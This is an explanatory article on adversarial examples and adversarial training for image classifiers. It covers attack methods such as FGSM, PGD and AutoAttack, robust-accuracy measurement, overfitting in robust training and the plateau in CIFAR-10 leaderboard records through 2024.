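# A decade of adversarial training in image classifiers and the plateau in robust accuracy

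## Adversarial examples and how robust accuracy is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning system get it wrong. The best-known examples are images that look unchanged to a person but that an image classifier labels differently from the originals. Researchers have studied the problem in its present form since 2013. Their main defence since 2017 has been adversarial training, in which they attack the classifier while it learns and train it on the attacked images. On CIFAR-10, the benchmark they use most, this method and its refinements raised the share of images classified correctly under attack from 44% to 74% by 2024. Both percentages depend on what the attacker is allowed to do and on how good the tester's attacks are.

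### Classifiers, CIFAR-10 and the first attacks

An image classifier takes the brightness values of an image's pixels, computes a score for each class, and answers with the highest-scoring class. The scores depend on a large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts in many small steps. For each training image, a formula called the loss measures how badly the scores fit the correct label, and the gradient of the loss, computed with calculus, shows how to change each weight to reduce the loss. Most attacks use the same calculus but keep the weights fixed and change the pixels to increase the loss.

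In *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, Krizhevsky describes the 60,000 small colour images that he collected with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton. Each image belongs to one of ten non-overlapping classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Neither the automobile class nor the truck class includes pickup trucks. There are 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with 1,000 test images per class, so each test image accounts for 0.01 percentage points of accuracy and random guessing scores about 10%. Each image measures 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so the classifier receives an image as a list of 3,072 numbers.

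Two groups published attacks of this general kind on classifiers in 2013. One came from computer security, where attackers had long disguised spam and malware to get past filters. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013, posted online in 2017) assumes an attacker who knows the classifier perfectly and may move a sample only a fixed distance from its starting point. The attack follows the gradient of the classifier's score step by step, returning the sample to the boundary of the permitted region whenever it leaves. The group used it to get malicious PDF files past detectors. *AdversariaLib* (2016), which presents the same group's software library, shows the attack on a simple classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. The program alters a 3 a little at a time until the classifier labels it a 7.

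Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, a paper on deep neural networks. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. For every image and network they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. Random noise was far less effective. On handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly labelled, while adversarial changes roughly one-sixteenth as large left none. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different images, which made it hard to attribute the errors to a quirk of one training run.

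### What the attacker may do

A claim that a classifier is robust means little unless it specifies the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) uses the security term "threat model" for a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The capabilities need limits because an attacker who can change an image freely could replace a cat with a dog, and a classifier should not be expected to answer "cat" for the resulting image.

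In the standard CIFAR-10 test, any wrong label counts as a success for the attacker. The attack is white-box, meaning the attacker knows the classifier's architecture, weights and any added defence. Carlini and colleagues justify this assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography that a system must stay secure even when its design is public.

The perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), limits the size of the change. If $\delta$ is the list of changes to the 3,072 values, the usual rule is

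$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon = 8/255.$$

The expression on the left is the l-infinity norm, the largest single change in the list. The attacker may change all 3,072 values at once, but none by more than 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, about 3% of the brightness range. Papers that rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1 often write this limit as 0.031.

A colour value of 120 can thus end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Someone who enlarges the two images and compares them side by side may see a faint coloured grain in a flat patch of sky, but there is very little to notice in fur or foliage. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) states that images this close "will appear visually identical", though this is a judgement rather than the result of a test on viewers. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020),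 the public leaderboard for robust classifiers, relies on a related assumption. It uses budgets from earlier work that are meant to be small enough to leave the true label unchanged.

Real attackers don't have to keep their changes within the 8/255 limit, and someone who puts a sticker on a road sign exceeds it. Carlini and colleagues call all such distance limits "highly limited" as a model of real threats. They still defend using them, because the limits are precise enough to test and a classifier that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. Passing the test does not imply that a classifier will withstand more realistic attacks.

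### One step and many steps

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used linear classifiers to explain why such a small change matters. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of its inputs. If there are $n$ inputs and the weights have average magnitude $m$, an attacker who moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 inputs and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the shift is about $96m$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If the weights are all about equally large, the typical shift is only $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, which is less than $2m$ in this example. This argument is a proof only for linear classifiers, but Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen.

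The hypothesis suggested a very cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the weights and $L$ the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry per pixel value, which is positive where brightening the pixel would raise the loss and negative where darkening it would. The attacker uses only the signs of these entries and, in a single step, shifts every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the pixels, no attack within the budget could do better.

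In a deep network the loss surface bends, and a direction that was right at the original image may be wrong eight brightness steps away. The remedy is to take smaller steps and look again after each. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced an iterative version of FGSM along these lines, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack under the name projected gradient descent (PGD), usually with a random starting point inside the budget:

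$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

The step size is $\alpha$, the set of permitted changes is $S$, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns the nearest permitted image. Under the l-infinity rule the projection is a simple clipping of each value by itself. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) writes it out on the 0-to-255 scale, with $x'$ for the value after the step:

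$$\operatorname{Clip}(x') = \min\{255,\; x+\varepsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x-\varepsilon,\; x'\}\}.$$

Suppose an attack is already a few steps old, with a step size of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. The next step might treat three of the 3,072 values like this:

| Original value | Value before the step | Sign of the gradient | After the step of 2 | Permitted range | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
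| 120 | 125 | + | 127 | 112 to 128 | 127 |
| 200 | 207 | + | 209 | 192 to 208 | 208 |
| 3 | 1 | − | −1 | 0 to 11 | 0 |

The value that began at 120 is still within its budget, so it keeps its full step. The value that began at 200 is one over its budget, so clipping brings it back to 208. The value that began at 3 is well within its budget, but brightness cannot go below 0. The attacker then recomputes the gradient at the new image and repeats the process. Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps on CIFAR-10 during training and 20 in their hardest test.

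"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" also checks whether PGD misses stronger adversarial examples. It restarts PGD from 100,000 random points on several test images and finds that the final losses are close together, with no outliers. The paper therefore conjectures that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, but grants that isolated points with much higher loss might exist that the search did not reach.

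### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy, in the strict definition that Croce and colleagues give, is the share that it labels correctly for every permitted change:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\, f(x_i+\delta) = y_i \ \text{ for all } \ \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \,\big].$$

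Here $N$ is the number of test images, $f$ gives the classifier's answer, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The permitted changes include leaving the image unchanged, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

Robust accuracy is hard to calculate exactly because the classifier must be correct for all the changes an attacker is allowed to make to an image. Even an attacker who keeps to whole brightness steps has up to 17 choices for each of 3,072 values, or up to about $10^{3780}$ candidate images for a single photograph. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard (nobody knows an efficient general method for such problems) even for networks with a single layer. Random sampling does not help much either, since failures are rare and an attacker looks for them deliberately. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that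 fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure.

Testers measure robust accuracy by running an attack and counting the images that the classifier still labels correctly. If the attack succeeds on an image, it has found a permitted change that produces a wrong label. If it fails, there may be no such change, or the attack may have missed it. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true one, because it counts every truly robust image and any others that the attack failed to break. Athalye and colleagues describe the same asymmetry for defenders, who have to show that no attack can succeed, since one success is enough to break a defence.

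A classifier's measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used to test it. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, but its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by more than ten points.

### AutoAttack

Ordinary PGD requires choosing a step size, a number of steps and a loss. In a paper that proposes a defence, the defence's inventor usually makes these choices, and every poor choice makes the defence look better. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack to remove these choices, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four.

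Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, which starts at twice the budget. At preset checkpoints, the attack halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving it, the attack resumes from the best image found.

The two versions differ in the loss that they try to raise. One uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which has a known weak spot. When a classifier gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. A designer can bring this about, even by accident, just by multiplying all the scores by a large constant, which changes none of the classifier's answers. For the other version Croce and Hein devised the difference of logits ratio. It divides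 the lead of the best-scoring wrong class over the correct class by the gap between the highest and the third-highest of all the scores $s$:

$$\text{DLR} = \frac{s_{\text{best wrong}} - s_{\text{correct}}}{s_{\text{highest}} - s_{\text{third}}}.$$

Multiplying every score by a constant does not change the logit ratio, because the constant cancels out. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that targets each of nine wrong classes in turn. The new loss lowered robust accuracy more than the new step rule did. Averaged over the classifiers that Croce and Hein tested under the l-infinity rule, the automatic step size lowered robust accuracy from 54.84% (the best fixed-step PGD) to 54.00% with cross-entropy, and replacing cross-entropy with the logit ratio lowered it further to 48.53%.

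The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, rather than the change that gives the highest loss within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that move the model's output scores towards a wrong label, for up to 5,000 queries. It is often the weakest of the four on CIFAR-10, but it still works when a defence has made the gradients useless.

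Results for three of the CIFAR-10 classifiers that Croce and Hein tested show why they used a mixture of attacks. One classifier comes from Mądry and colleagues, and the other two come from 2020 papers by Pang and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues. All figures are the percentage of test images that the classifier labelled correctly.

| Classifier | Clean | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, logit ratio | FAB | Square | All four | Original paper's figure |
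|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

The three gradient-based attacks agree to within half a point on the Mądry network, which fits the conjecture that PGD comes close to the worst case for that network. The network of Pang and colleagues appears almost fully robust to attacks that use the cross-entropy loss, but it has no robustness to attacks that use the logit ratio. FAB never succeeded against the network of Xiao and colleagues, and random search without gradients beat every gradient-based attack on it.

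Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on every classifier and dataset. Across 49 classifiers without random components, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack. A fixed attack can miss adversarial examples that an attack designed for a particular defence would find, so RobustBench also accepts results from these tailored attacks and records the lower robust accuracy.

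Certified robustness is a mathematical proof that no change within the budget alters the classifier's answer on a given image. The share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with such a proof is a lower bound on its robust accuracy, while its accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Croce and Hein reported both bounds for one network trained on MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits. A proof covered 93.32% of the test images, and 93.96% were still classified correctly under AutoAttack, so the true robust accuracy lies between those figures. In 2020 they judged that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with large budgets.

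## How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training images as they are. For adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that any permitted change to it could cause:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over images and their labels. In the inner maximum, the attacker seeks the worst permitted change while the weights stay fixed. In the outer minimum, the trainer seeks weights for which that change does little harm. If the inner maximum were close to zero for every image, no permitted change could produce a wrong label. In practice, training uses PGD to approximate that maximum.

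In the outer problem, changing the weights also changes which $\delta$ is worst, so it isn't obvious that training on one fixed attacked image moves the weights in the right direction. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, shows that for smooth functions, the gradient computed at the worst point can be used to reduce the maximum. Neural networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, because their loss has kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiment instead, and found that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily during training.

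### One training step

A single step on CIFAR-10 goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels, for example 128 of them.
2. Move each image to a random point within the perturbation budget.
3. Keep the weights fixed and run PGD with a step size of 2/255. Attacks of 10 iterations are now common, against the 7 of Mądry and colleagues.
4. Give the attacked images their original labels and compute the classifier's average loss on them.
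5. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it.
6. Discard the attacked images.

The attack has to start afresh at each training step because an image that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in trying several random starting points within a step, since training returns to each image many times and picks a new starting point each time.

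Robustness cost their network about eight points of clean accuracy, since ordinary training brought the same architecture to 95.2%.

### TRADES

The objective of Mądry and colleagues has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues added one in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). They first split robust error, the share of images that an attacker can get misclassified, into two parts. Natural error is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that are close enough to the boundary between two classes for a permitted change to push them across. For the Mądry network under 20-step PGD, natural error is 12.7% and boundary error is 41.5%, giving a robust error of 54.2%.

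Their method, TRADES, has one term for each part. In the notation of Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, with $p_\theta(x)$ for the class probabilities that the classifier gives for image $x$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x),\, p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

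The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. It penalizes the classifier for changing its answer under attack, which pushes the boundary away from the images. The first term is needed because the second does not use the correct label and would be zero even for a useless classifier that gave every image the same probabilities.

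The weight $\beta$ sets the exchange rate between the two. Zhang and colleagues trained a fairly small network on CIFAR-10 with ten values of $\beta$ and tested it with 20-step PGD. Four of the ten show the pattern:

| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

Increasing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 raises robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 4. Increasing it from 3 to 5 adds only 1 point of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 2. With a larger network and $\beta = 6$, TRADES reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% robust accuracy, compared with 47.04% robust accuracy for the Mądry network under the same attack.

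TRADES is still in use. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues used it with $\beta = 5$ to train the classifier that reached 74% robust accuracy in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024).

### What a training step costs

Training compute is usually measured in FLOPs, single arithmetic operations on real numbers. A more convenient unit here is the forward pass, in which the network computes its scores from an image. A backward pass then computes gradients, starting from the loss and working back through the layers. In ordinary training, it computes two gradients at each layer, one for the layer's weights and one for its inputs, which is used to compute the gradients in the layer before it. Across all layers, each of these two calculations takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so an ordinary training step takes about as much compute as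 $1 + 2 = 3$ forward passes.

An attack changes only the pixels, so it can skip the gradients for the weights, and its backward pass costs about 1 instead of 2. Bartoldson and colleagues used this to count the cost of a TRADES step with a 10-step attack:

| Part of the step | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Scores for the unaltered image, which the attack needs for comparison | 1 |
| Ten attack steps, each with one forward and one backward pass | 20 |
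| Forward passes on the unaltered and the attacked image for the loss | 2 |
| Backward pass through both images to the weights | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

The method uses 27 passes where ordinary training uses 3, so it takes nine times as much compute. Reusing the scores for the unaltered image would save one pass and reduce the ratio to 8.7.

The same reasoning gives a formula for the simpler objective of Mądry and colleagues. With $K$ attack steps, the attack takes $2K$ units of compute and the training update takes 3, so adversarial training takes $(2K+3)/3$ times as much compute as ordinary training. The ratio is 5.7 for their 7 steps and 7.7 for 10 steps. By this count, TRADES adds 17% to the compute needed for training with a 10-step attack. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate only 8%, partly because they allow for just one extra forward pass. Under either estimate, the attack uses most of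 the compute. Zhang and colleagues, who were describing speed rather than the amount of computation, said adversarial training was typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

### One-step attacks and catastrophic overfitting

A one-step attack would bring the ratio down to $5/3$. Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM images and found that, at large budgets, the networks had no robustness to PGD. FGSM produces such a narrow set of images that the network can learn to handle only those. At small budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds much the same images as PGD, and one-step training is then a reasonable substitute.

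One-step training checks the loss at a single point per image, found by following the gradient at the original image. The loss at that point can be low because it is low throughout the budget, or because the loss surface bends so that the gradient leads to a harmless point while losses remain high elsewhere. The training loss looks the same in both cases, but PGD can find the high losses that FGSM misses.

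*Fast is better than free* (2020) revived one-step training by starting FGSM from a random point within the budget. It also introduced the term "catastrophic overfitting" for a failure of one-step training in which robust accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to 0%, even on the training images, while the network still resists one-step attacks. In a comparison in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), plain FGSM training without early stopping ended at 0.00% robust accuracy, while 10-step PGD training ended at 50.48%.

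A random start delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that on CIFAR-10 a random start delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70 (an epoch is one pass through the training set). Practitioners can limit the damage by testing the network with PGD on a small batch of training images as they go and stopping when accuracy plunges.

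Researchers have disagreed from the beginning about why the random start helps. An early suggestion was that it makes the training attacks more varied. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* argues instead that a random start makes the final change shorter on average, and FGSM's assumption of a linear loss is more accurate over short distances. An experiment in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) removed the random start and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began. The network collapsed and recovered several times and kept its robust accuracy, so a random start is evidently not essential if something else helps the network recover.

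Later remedies change the loss surface or the attack. GradAlign penalizes the network when its gradients at the original and the attacked image point in different directions, which keeps the loss closer to linear but requires extra computation. N-FGSM uses stronger noise and leaves out the clipping. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) argues that such fixes come without an adequate explanation of the mechanism.

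Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, looked for the cause in the shape of the gradient. They noticed that the collapse occurs in training under the l-infinity rule but not under the l2 rule, which limits the ordinary Euclidean length of the change. To measure how widely a gradient $g$ is spread over the pixel values, they used

$$\mathrm{PR}_1 = \left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2,$$

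where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries and $\|g\|_2$ is its Euclidean length. On CIFAR-10 this runs from 1, if a single value carries the whole gradient, to 3,072, if all carry equal shares. FGSM ignores these differences and moves every value by the full budget. If only 30 values carried the gradient in equal shares, the FGSM change would point about 84 degrees away from it, and nearly all of its length would come from values that the gradient gave no reason to move. Mehouachi and Jabari propose that collapse happens when concentrated gradients meet these large changes. They reported competitive robustness from a one-step attack that adjusts its norm to the concentration, with no added noise or penalty. That supports their account, though a remedy can work without its explanation being right.

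*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) focuses on one-step attack images that fail to mislead the classifier. Training on these images distorts the class boundary, which produces more of them, and suppressing them can prevent the collapse. FGSM training with a random start collapsed in the ninth epoch at a budget of 16/255, twice the usual size. Lin also found that collapsed networks rely on "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which help them resist the training attack but don't make them robust. These accounts may well describe the same event, but researchers have not agreed on a single mechanism.

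### Robust overfitting

Training on full PGD avoids the sudden collapse but still overfits gradually. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising, while robust accuracy on the test images peaks and then falls. In ordinary deep learning, by contrast, people usually train for as long as they can, because accuracy on test images tends to keep improving or at least hold steady even after the network has memorized the training set.

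On CIFAR-10 the peak came shortly after epoch 100, when the training schedule first reduced the learning rate, the size of the weight adjustments. Robust accuracy reached 56.8% and then declined to 48.6% by the end of training. The same thing happened on other datasets, including SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers:

| Dataset | Budget (l-infinity) | Best robust accuracy (%) | At the end of training (%) |
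|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

Smoother learning-rate schedules made the decline in robust accuracy more gradual but did not prevent it, and they also lowered the peak. Rice and colleagues also tried standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalizing large weights, masking parts of the images and blending pairs of images. None of these alone did better than early stopping, which keeps the weights from the best point in training. Using the test images to choose that point would have slightly inflated the measured accuracy, so they set aside 1,000 training images to choose it. The classifier chosen this way had a robust accuracy of 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the best one they could have chosen using the test set.

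Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match the gains of virtually all the recent improvements to the adversarial training algorithm. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%, so its published result had depended on stopping at the right time. When they stopped the original PGD method early, using the same architecture and attack, it reached 57.7%, slightly above the best published TRADES result of 56.6%. The apparent lead of TRADES in robust accuracy had therefore come largely from when training stopped, though the method still gives control over the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

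Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, propose that networks lose robustness late in training because they rely less on features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, help distinguish automobiles and trucks from the eight other classes in CIFAR-10. But they also raise the truck score of an automobile image, and the usual labels treat any probability for "truck" as an error. This hardly matters early in training, when the loss is high anyway. Later, the network can reduce its training loss further only by relying less on wheels and more on details peculiar to automobiles, which makes it easier to fool on new images.

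Wei and colleagues measured how similar the features behind different classes were at several points in training. The overlap grew until robust accuracy peaked, at epoch 108 of 200, and had shrunk considerably by the end. With a budget of 2/255, the overfitting was milder. If losing shared features causes the overfitting, that would also explain why soft labels help, since they spread some probability over related classes, usually by copying the outputs of another network. Wei and colleagues cite an improvement from 41% to 48% on CIFAR-10 with soft labels. Their evidence on real images is mostly correlational, so the loss of shared features could accompany the overfitting without causing it. Lin suggests that networks memorize particular training patterns too thoroughly, and applies this broader explanation to ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting.

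### Changes outside the budget and the lack of proof

The objective covers only the changes in the set $S$, so it does not train the network to handle a rotated image or one with a sticker on it. Robustness sometimes carries over to other changes. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network under the l-infinity rule, and it also resisted sizeable changes under the l2 rule. But its accuracy fell sharply once the l-infinity budget slightly exceeded the one used in training. Other researchers have extended adversarial training to rotations and to several kinds of change at once, but they had to include those changes in the training attack.

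Adversarial training does not prove that a network is robust, even within the budget, because the training attack may miss the most damaging change to an image. In the extreme case, called catastrophic overfitting, the training attack finds almost no changes that fool the network, while a stronger attack succeeds on every image. Proving robustness requires a separate calculation, and Rice and colleagues note that methods for this do not always scale to large image networks.

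## The leaderboard record and what produced the gains

### From a fixed classifier to a fixed attack

In 2017 Mądry and colleagues invited other researchers to break a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained adversarially. They published the training code and the architecture on the contest's page, *cifar10 challenge* (2017), but kept the weights secret so that participants could not compute the network's gradients. Participants could still use the public code to train a similar network and create adversarial examples for it, since such examples often fool other networks too. On 10 December 2017 the group released the weights and opened a leaderboard for white-box attacks. A parallel contest on handwritten digits, *mnist challenge* (2017), followed the same plan and accepted new attacks until May 2022.

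The contest tested the robust accuracy of one network very thoroughly. Croce and colleagues noted in their RobustBench paper that the best attack on the white-box leaderboard beat the second best by only 0.03 percentage points, or three test images, and that the second beat the third by 0.04. Since attackers working separately got such similar results, the network's true robust accuracy is probably not far below what they measured. But a contest over one classifier could not show whether some other defence was better. Researchers also routinely tested new attacks on this network and the TRADES network, and Croce and colleagues suspected that some attacks already overfitted to those two.

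RobustBench launched in 2020. Its organizers run the same attack on every submitted classifier and rank the classifiers by the results.

A classifier must meet three conditions to be admitted to the leaderboard. Its gradients with respect to the pixels must generally be non-zero, because gradient-based attacks can't use zero gradients. It must always give the same answer for the same image, because random answers make the gradients noisy and leave robust accuracy without a single definition. And it must not solve an optimization problem while classifying, because that makes the gradients extremely hard or impossible to compute. Submitters also need a public paper describing the method and must share the trained weights with the organizers, though not necessarily publicly.

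Croce and colleagues accepted that these conditions could bias the leaderboard, since a defence that violates one might still be good. They considered reliable scores more important than admitting every kind of defence, and promised to relax the conditions if someone found a reliable standard test for the excluded kinds.

For each entry, the leaderboard's "AutoAttack" column gives the standard robust accuracy, and its "best known" column gives the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has produced. For most entries, the two differ by at most a few hundredths of a point. AutoAttack issues a warning when Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the gradient-based attacks' result, because that suggests the gradients were misleading.

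The record holder depends on which leaderboard column is used to rank the classifiers. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, names a classifier with an added component called MeanSparse as the most robust on CIFAR-10, based on its AutoAttack score of 75.28%. A stronger attack lowers that score to 73.10%, which puts the classifier in second place. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 scores below come from the "best known" column, except those for work not on the leaderboard.

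### The record and its pace

The table shows the main steps in the CIFAR-10 record under the l-infinity rule at 8/255, with accuracies in percent. It leaves out a few small or short-lived improvements, such as 60.04% in 2020. A WideResNet is a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters over the image. The two numbers in its name give its depth in layers and its width relative to a basic design.

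| Date | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Network | Images added to the original 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | 44.04 | 87.14 | WideResNet-34-10 | none |
| 2019 | 53.08 | 84.92 | WideResNet-34-10 | none |
| 2019 | 59.53 | 89.69 | WideResNet-28-10 | real |
| October 2020 | 65.87 | 91.10 | WideResNet-70-16 | real |
| March 2021 | 66.56 | 92.23 | WideResNet-70-16 | real |
| 2023 | 70.69 | 93.25 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated |
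| 2023 | 71.07 | 93.27 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated |
| April 2024 | 73.71 | 93.68 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated |

The first row is Mądry and colleagues' original network, the second is TRADES, and the last is Bartoldson and colleagues' classifier. The organizers ran AutoAttack on the older networks too, so the early scores are not inflated by the weaker attacks used at the time.

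Clean accuracy rose along with robust accuracy over the whole period, so the gains did not come only from sacrificing clean accuracy for robustness, the trade-off that TRADES controls. Bunzel compared the robust classifiers with the best ordinary one, which scores 99.5% on CIFAR-10. Their clean accuracy was lower by an average of 12.0 points across all 98 robust entries and 5.9 points for the ten with the highest AutoAttack scores.

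The record rose 21.8 points from June 2017 to October 2020, or about 6.6 points a year. It then rose 7.8 points by April 2024, or 2.2 a year. No entry has raised it since. The top score is still 73.71% in a copy of the RobustBench table from April 2026, and the 98 entries that Bunzel counted in July 2026 all date from 2018 to 2024.

Percentage points can exaggerate a slowdown, because each further point may be harder to win as a score approaches 100%. One way to allow for this is to measure progress in log-odds. For a robust accuracy $p$, written as a fraction, the log-odds are

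$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

the logarithm of the number of correct answers per error. The network of Mądry and colleagues gave 0.79 correct answers per error under attack, the record holder of October 2020 gave 1.93, and the one of April 2024 gave 2.80. The log-odds of these three are −0.24, 0.66 and 1.03, so they rose by 0.27 a year in the first period and 0.11 a year in the second. Progress was 2.9 times as fast in the first period when counted in points and 2.5 times as fast in log-odds. The squeeze near 100% therefore explains little of the difference.

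The choice of dividing date explains much more. In October 2020 a single paper raised the record by more than five points, and the calculation above assigns that whole gain to the first period. If the first period instead ends just before that paper, when the record was about 60%, the two periods look much alike. The comparison also depends on which classifiers are counted. From 2019 to 2021 the record-holding classifiers were trained on real photographs from outside CIFAR-10, while every later one used generated images instead. Among classifiers trained without outside photographs, the best score was 57.14% in October 2020, and progress was faster after that date than before it.

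| Way of counting | Points per year, 2017–2020 | Points per year, 2020–2024 | Log-odds per year, 2017–2020 | Log-odds per year, 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All entries, divided after the October 2020 record | 6.6 | 2.2 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| All entries, divided just before it | 4.8 | 3.9 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Only entries without outside photographs | 3.9 | 4.7 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

The evidence for a gradual slowdown before April 2024 is therefore weaker than it appears from the first row. The record rose in jumps, and most of the large ones came when researchers found a new source of training images.

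### What better training methods achieved

Entries trained only on the 50,000 original images show how much changes in the training method can help without new data. The best score among them rose from 57.14% in October 2020 to 58.09% in 2024, a gain of 95 test images out of 10,000. Six entries beat the 2020 score. According to their titles, they filtered the training data, made the training attack learnable, changed how images are varied during training, or copied the softened outputs of another network.

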